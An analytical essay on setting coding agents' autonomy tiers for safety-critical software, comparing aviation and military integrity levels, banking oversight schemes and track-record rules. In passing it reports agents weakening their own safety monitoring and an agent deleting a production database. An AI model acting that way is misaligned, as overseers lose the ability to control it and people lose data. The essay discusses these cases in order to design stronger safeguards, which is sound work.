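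Many developers already do something similar without formal levels. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, half said they required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 63% required approval or warnings before an agent took a risky action. Of those who answered a question about line-by-line review of agents' code, 69% agreed that it could not keep up.

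DO-178C is already partly consistent with the proposal. It doesn't require anyone to read the source code at Level D, so a company could already use Tier 4 there. At Level C, the proposal is looser than the standard, which requires all the code to be checked against its low-level requirements. If people read only a sample, a qualified tool would have to check the rest. At Level A, the proposal is stricter, because DO-178C allows an agent to write whole changes as long as the required checks are done afterward.

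### Standards that grade on two scales

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by more than the harm it could do. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) explains that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". It therefore crosses the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5:

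| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: leaves time to step in, or tells an operator to act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: needs someone or something else to complete a command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
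| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This is the 2012 matrix. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended edition from September 2023 as the current one.

Each index has a minimum set of tasks. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

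The landing gear warning is semi-autonomous because it tells the crew to act at once. If the safety engineers rate a wheels-up landing as catastrophic, the warning gets index 1, which requires code analysis. If they rate it as critical, one step less severe, the warning gets index 2, which doesn't require code analysis.

A company could copy the military matrix for coding agents by replacing the software's control over the hardware with the agent's control over the code. The proposal uses severity to set the agent's autonomy, whereas the matrix takes control as an input and sets the amount of checking. Under the matrix, an agent could work at Tier 4 even on Level A software if the company added enough other checks to make up for the missing reader. This is more flexible, but it works only if those checks catch what a reader would have caught, and few checks catch misread requirements.

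Under MIL-STD-882E, a project that skips the tasks at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then decides, in writing, whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A similar rule for agents would let a team exceed its tier only if a named manager had accepted the consequences.

Aviation's tool qualification levels and TR 5469 also use two scales, so none of these schemes relies on severity alone.

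### Tiering schemes in use

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, set a rule for AI-written software in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026. The military services and agencies must set up a risk-based review process in which, at a minimum, a person reviews and approves AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Other AI-generated code must go through much the same review and testing as hand-written code, but each service or agency can decide how much of that work people do. Projects must also record which models and versions they used. The rule therefore divides agents' work into two categories, critical and other, although the department's own safety standard has five grades.

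Banks face a similar problem, since regulators want people to oversee decisions such as loan approvals. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three degrees of oversight and illustrates them with a fictional bank. To change the threshold for approving credit, the agent must wait for a person to approve its plan, and a person must also approve the release. For the screen where customers make transfers, the agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves only the release. The agent can add a field to an internal log and release the change without human approval.

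The choice depends on whether regulators treat the function as strategic, how close it is to customers, whether the bank could undo the change, and how sensitive the data are. Using a model rather than results from a real bank, Kang estimates that the bank would keep 84% to 97% of the agents' speed.

Other schemes grade the agent instead of the code it writes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores twelve features, such as how far damage could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A coding tool that only completes lines averages 1.17, close to the minimum of 1, but it is in the second tier because its worst score is 2. Using the worst score is sensible because an average can hide one serious danger. But the tool would get the same tier whether it was completing lines for a website or a flight computer.

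Navneet (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, sorts agents' actions into suggestive, generative, autonomous and destructive, and cites an incident in which an agent deleted a database at Replit, a coding platform. The integrity level of the software an agent is working on doesn't reflect this kind of harm. For example, an agent improving a Level D screen could delete the test records for the Level A software.

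OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a working example of Tier 4. Engineers describe tasks, and agents write the changes and revise them until all the reviewing agents approve. People may review a change but do not have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. This shows that a company can run a software project this way, but not that the method is suitable for software whose failure could kill people.

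Some authors describe an agent's autonomy using the levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a person drives to one that drives itself. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) compares an agent that writes a function on request to a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. The comparison is useful for naming levels but misleading about supervision. A driver sees within seconds that the car is leaving its lane, whereas a fault in an alarm may stay hidden until the first emergency.

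None of these schemes uses DAL or SIL. The closest is Eskube's *Tiered Governance Model for AI Usage in the Safety Lifecycle* (May 2026), a draft from an internal brainstorm that would combine the ASIL with the stage of development and the type of activity. There is also little evidence that tiering works. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends restricting agents on high-risk tasks, but notes that studies still have to establish whether this preserves productivity and whether developers find ways around it.

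### How many defects get through?

The expected number of escaped defects, the faults that get past every check, is

escaped defects = changes × share that are faulty × share of faults that the checks miss

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to Level A software and 1,000 to Level D software, and 5% of the changes at each level are faulty. These figures and the miss rates below are invented for illustration.

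| | Level A | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 50 | 50 |
| Share the checks miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Escaped defects | 0.05 | 5 |

The Level D software ends up with 100 times as many defects, so a reviewer who halved the escaped defects would remove 2.5 from the Level D software and only 0.025 from the Level A software. This seems at first to count against the proposal to assign reviewers to Level A.

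But the reviewer still belongs at Level A if a defect there does, on average, more than 100 times as much harm as one at Level D, which it very probably does. Aviation's usual targets allow the failures associated with Level C to occur 10,000 times as often as those associated with Level A, and Level D failures are milder still. Tier 4 also removes little at Level D, because the standard never required anyone to read that code.

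The proposal looks worse when the faults are of different kinds. Suppose that 10 of the 50 faulty Level A changes are misreadings, such as "locked" for "down and locked", and that the checks catch only half of these because the checkers share the misunderstanding. Five misreadings escape, and the other 40 faults add only 0.04 escaped defects. The Level A software now has as many escaped defects as the Level D software, and each Level A defect is far more dangerous.

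An integrity level indicates how much harm a defect could do and determines which checks the standard requires. It does not measure how often an agent makes mistakes or how well those checks catch them.

### Where levels give the wrong answer

The proposal gives agents the most freedom where the standard requires the least checking. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at Level D, so an extra line of code like the one that silenced repeated gear warnings could pass unnoticed. Such lines may also become more common, because agents make it easy to add features to minor software.

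A company can address this by requiring extra automatic checks for Tier 4. Coverage analysis, static analysis and hidden tests use computer time, which is cheap, and a project is free to run them at Level D. They would catch many coding mistakes but not a wrong requirement, so a person should still read the requirements at Level D, even if nobody reads the code.

Software at different levels often uses the same libraries, build scripts and test equipment. If an agent speeds up a rounding function for the Level D maintenance screen, and the Level A flight controls use the same function, the agent has changed Level A software with the autonomy allowed for Level D. A build script may have no software level, yet it can change the compiler settings for every program on the aircraft.

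The obvious remedy is to give each shared part the strictest level of anything that depends on it. Kang has a similar rule, under which code one step from a strategic function gets the strictest oversight and code further away gets the middle degree. Such a rule is easy to get wrong. Kang's procedure first checks for direct contact with customers and, if it finds any, assigns the middle degree and stops. An internal tool one step from credit approval therefore gets the strictest oversight, but a customer screen one step from credit approval gets only the middle degree. This is a counterexample to Kang's claim to prove that raising a risk factor never reduces oversight. A customer-facing change also skips the rule that sends doubtful cases to the strictest degree. Moving the strategic-function check and the doubtful-case rule to the start of the procedure would fix both problems.

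Even a correct rule can take away agents' autonomy over the code that many teams change most often. This happens if most of the code on an aircraft shares a few libraries and one build system, because those shared parts all become Level A. A company could keep separate copies of small libraries for the lower levels, but it would then have to maintain both.

If the maintenance screen shares a computer with the flight controls and the separation between them fails, the screen's integrity level no longer limits the harm it can do. This danger predates AI agents, and the operating system or hardware should enforce the separation at the flight controls' higher level. That is enough as long as the agent cannot edit the files that configure the separation, so those files should be at Tier 1.

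The agent's own limits need the same protection. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Instructing the agent not to merge Level B code is therefore a poor safeguard, and the system that stores the code should block the merge instead.

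The proposal would add to the pressure to classify software at a low level. A lower level already saves money because it requires less evidence, and under the proposal it would also free the team from human review. A manager might argue that the gear warning belongs at Level D because pilots have a checklist. If the safety engineers wrongly agreed, the software would lose both human review and most of its required evidence.

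Kang lists this kind of evasion among the threats to the scheme. Any incident or new link to a strategic function tightens oversight immediately, but compliance staff must approve any relaxation. An aircraft maker could similarly have safety engineers set the level before anyone decides whether to use an agent, and keep those engineers out of the team whose schedule depends on the answer. Organisations can also rate risks higher than a standard does. A US Air Force supplement for one of its test centres treats software risks that MIL-STD-882E calls "serious" as "high".

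Developers can also avoid the tiers without changing the classification. Eskube's draft warns of "silent drift", in which an engineer starts by using AI for emails and general questions and ends up using it for undeclared technical work. An engineer who pastes a Level A function into a chat model and copies the answer back may sincerely regard the result as their own code.

The integrity level does not indicate how hard a task is for an agent. A Level A program that compares three sensor readings and takes the middle one may need ten lines, while a Level D screen with many menus may need thousands. Designers often keep the most critical software simple on purpose.

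Agents' results vary widely between tasks even inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35% of those that would take four to eight.

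These percentages are not defect rates, because an agent that gives up and asks for help counts as a failure but does no damage. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. Still, the gap between 79% and 25% is large enough that a company would be ignoring much of what it knew if it gave an agent the same autonomy on both kinds of task because they had the same integrity level.

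Defenders of the proposal could say that the integrity level was meant to measure only harm, and that a company can add difficulty as a second factor. That is a good reply, but in making it they concede that the level alone should not determine an agent's autonomy.

### Three other ways to set the limit

**An agent's autonomy could depend on how easily its errors show.** This approach targets the share of faults that the checks miss. Suppose an agent makes two changes to Level B software. The first packs the landing gear's status into a message. A test can send every possible status and confirm that it comes back unchanged, so Tier 4 autonomy would carry little risk. The second sets how long the gear must be unlocked before the warning sounds. If the agent bases the test on the number it chose, any number would pass, so a person should choose the number even though the change is a single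 line.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes this approach much further, arguing that an independent agent should review agent-written code and that people should step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a stated risk threshold. The paper is right that human review cannot keep pace, but its claim that human review provides "no genuine assurance" is too strong, since reviewers in older studies found about half of the defects. An agent that wrongly takes "locked" to mean any lock will not report uncertainty, so the risk threshold has to catch that error. In safety-critical software, such a threshold would look a lot like an integrity level.

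The main weakness of judging by detectability is that engineers can only judge it for errors they have thought of.

Aviary, an open-source program for designing aircraft, has a contributor policy that limits AI use by life-cycle task. Contributors may submit AI-written code if they disclose it, test it and understand it, but AI must not write the unit tests, the documentation, or numerical data such as conversion factors. The policy excludes tests because somebody has to choose carefully which values to compare. This exclusion fits the evidence on tests written from faulty code, and it rules out Tier 5 at every integrity level. The policy reflects experience with present models, and the project says it may revise its recommendations as models improve.

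Tan also divides the work, setting AI's role and the assurance it needs separately for each unit of an engineering process. Eskube's draft suggests that AI use becomes more critical as a project advances, because fewer checks remain to catch its mistakes. That is true for an agent that judges the final test results, but misleading for requirements. Although requirements come first, wrong ones can pass every later check because the design, code and tests all follow from them. How critical an AI's task is depends on whether any later check compares the work with an independent source.

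A company can base an agent's autonomy on its record. The military standard excludes historical data because each program is different, but an agent may make thousands of similar changes, so a company can count how many were faulty. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. The agent earns each level separately for each class of task by scoring well enough on a fixed set of trials. It loses the level automatically if later results get worse, for example after an upgrade to its model.

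The difficulty is the length of the record required. Kang would let a bank relax oversight after at least 20 consecutive releases with no problems, if other conditions are also met. If the releases resemble independent trials, 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of changes are faulty takes about 300 consecutive changes without a fault. An agent could produce that many in weeks. But at Level A, where the tolerable rate is much lower, the supplier would probably replace the model before the record was long enough.

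A change also counts as clean only if someone checked it thoroughly for faults. At Level D, where few checks exist, an agent can build up a perfect record because nobody noticed its mistakes. The company would have to audit a few hundred Level D changes thoroughly to learn anything from that record. It would also need logs, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

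Organisations already base their trust on different things. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) identifies four approaches, which it calls operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. One of the organisations it describes sells crew-planning software to airlines, and a development lead there reports that AI now generates 22% of its production code.

### A combined rule for one landing gear system

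A company can combine these methods by letting each one set a maximum tier and using the lowest. For an aircraft's landing gear, the rules might be:

- The software level sets the starting tier, and a shared part takes the strictest level of anything that uses it.
- If a wrong result would look normal and no independent check would reveal it, the maximum is Tier 2.
- Without about 300 audited changes of the same kind by the same model, the maximum is Tier 3.
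- For requirements and the expected results of tests, the maximum is Tier 1, except at Level E.

The levels in the next table are assumptions, as are the agent's records.

| Work | Tier from the level alone | What else limits it | Combined tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that lowers and raises the gear (Level A) | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| Code for the gear warning (Level B) | 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| Expected test results for the gear warning (Level B) | 2 | A misreading here would hide the same misreading in the code | 1 |
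| Sensor library written for the maintenance screen (Level D) | 4 | The code that lowers the gear also uses it | 1 |
| Layout of the maintenance screen (Level D) | 4 | Nothing: mistakes are visible, and the agent has a long, audited record | 4 |
| Counter of landings, used to plan inspections (Level D) | 4 | A wrong count looks like a right one | 2 |
| Viewer for replaying old flights in the office (Level E) | 5 | The supplier has just replaced the model | 3 |

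The level alone gives the same answer as the combined rule in three of the seven rows and allows too much autonomy in the other four. The sensor library is the most dangerous of the four, because no one would have to read an agent's changes to the code that lowers the gear. The counter shows that two pieces of Level D software can deserve quite different treatment.

The combined rule takes more work. Somebody has to judge whether errors would be visible, keep the agent's record up to date, and trace which programs use each library. A program can do the tracing, and keeping the record is mostly logging and audits. But an engineer has to judge whether errors would be visible, and a team in a hurry could be as optimistic about that as about the integrity level, so the judgement should go into the plans that the regulator or assessor sees.

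Taking the lowest tier can also be too strict. Suppose engineers write and check a formal specification for one Level A function, and a qualified prover then shows that the compiled program meets it for every input. If the prover checks each new version, an agent could rewrite that function many times with less risk than if a person reviewed each one, yet the rule keeps the agent at Tier 1. A company could make an exception and let the agent merge any version that the prover accepts and that passes its timing analysis and its tests on the target computer. The agent would have no access to the specification, the prover's settings or the list of assumptions, which would stay with people at Tier 1.
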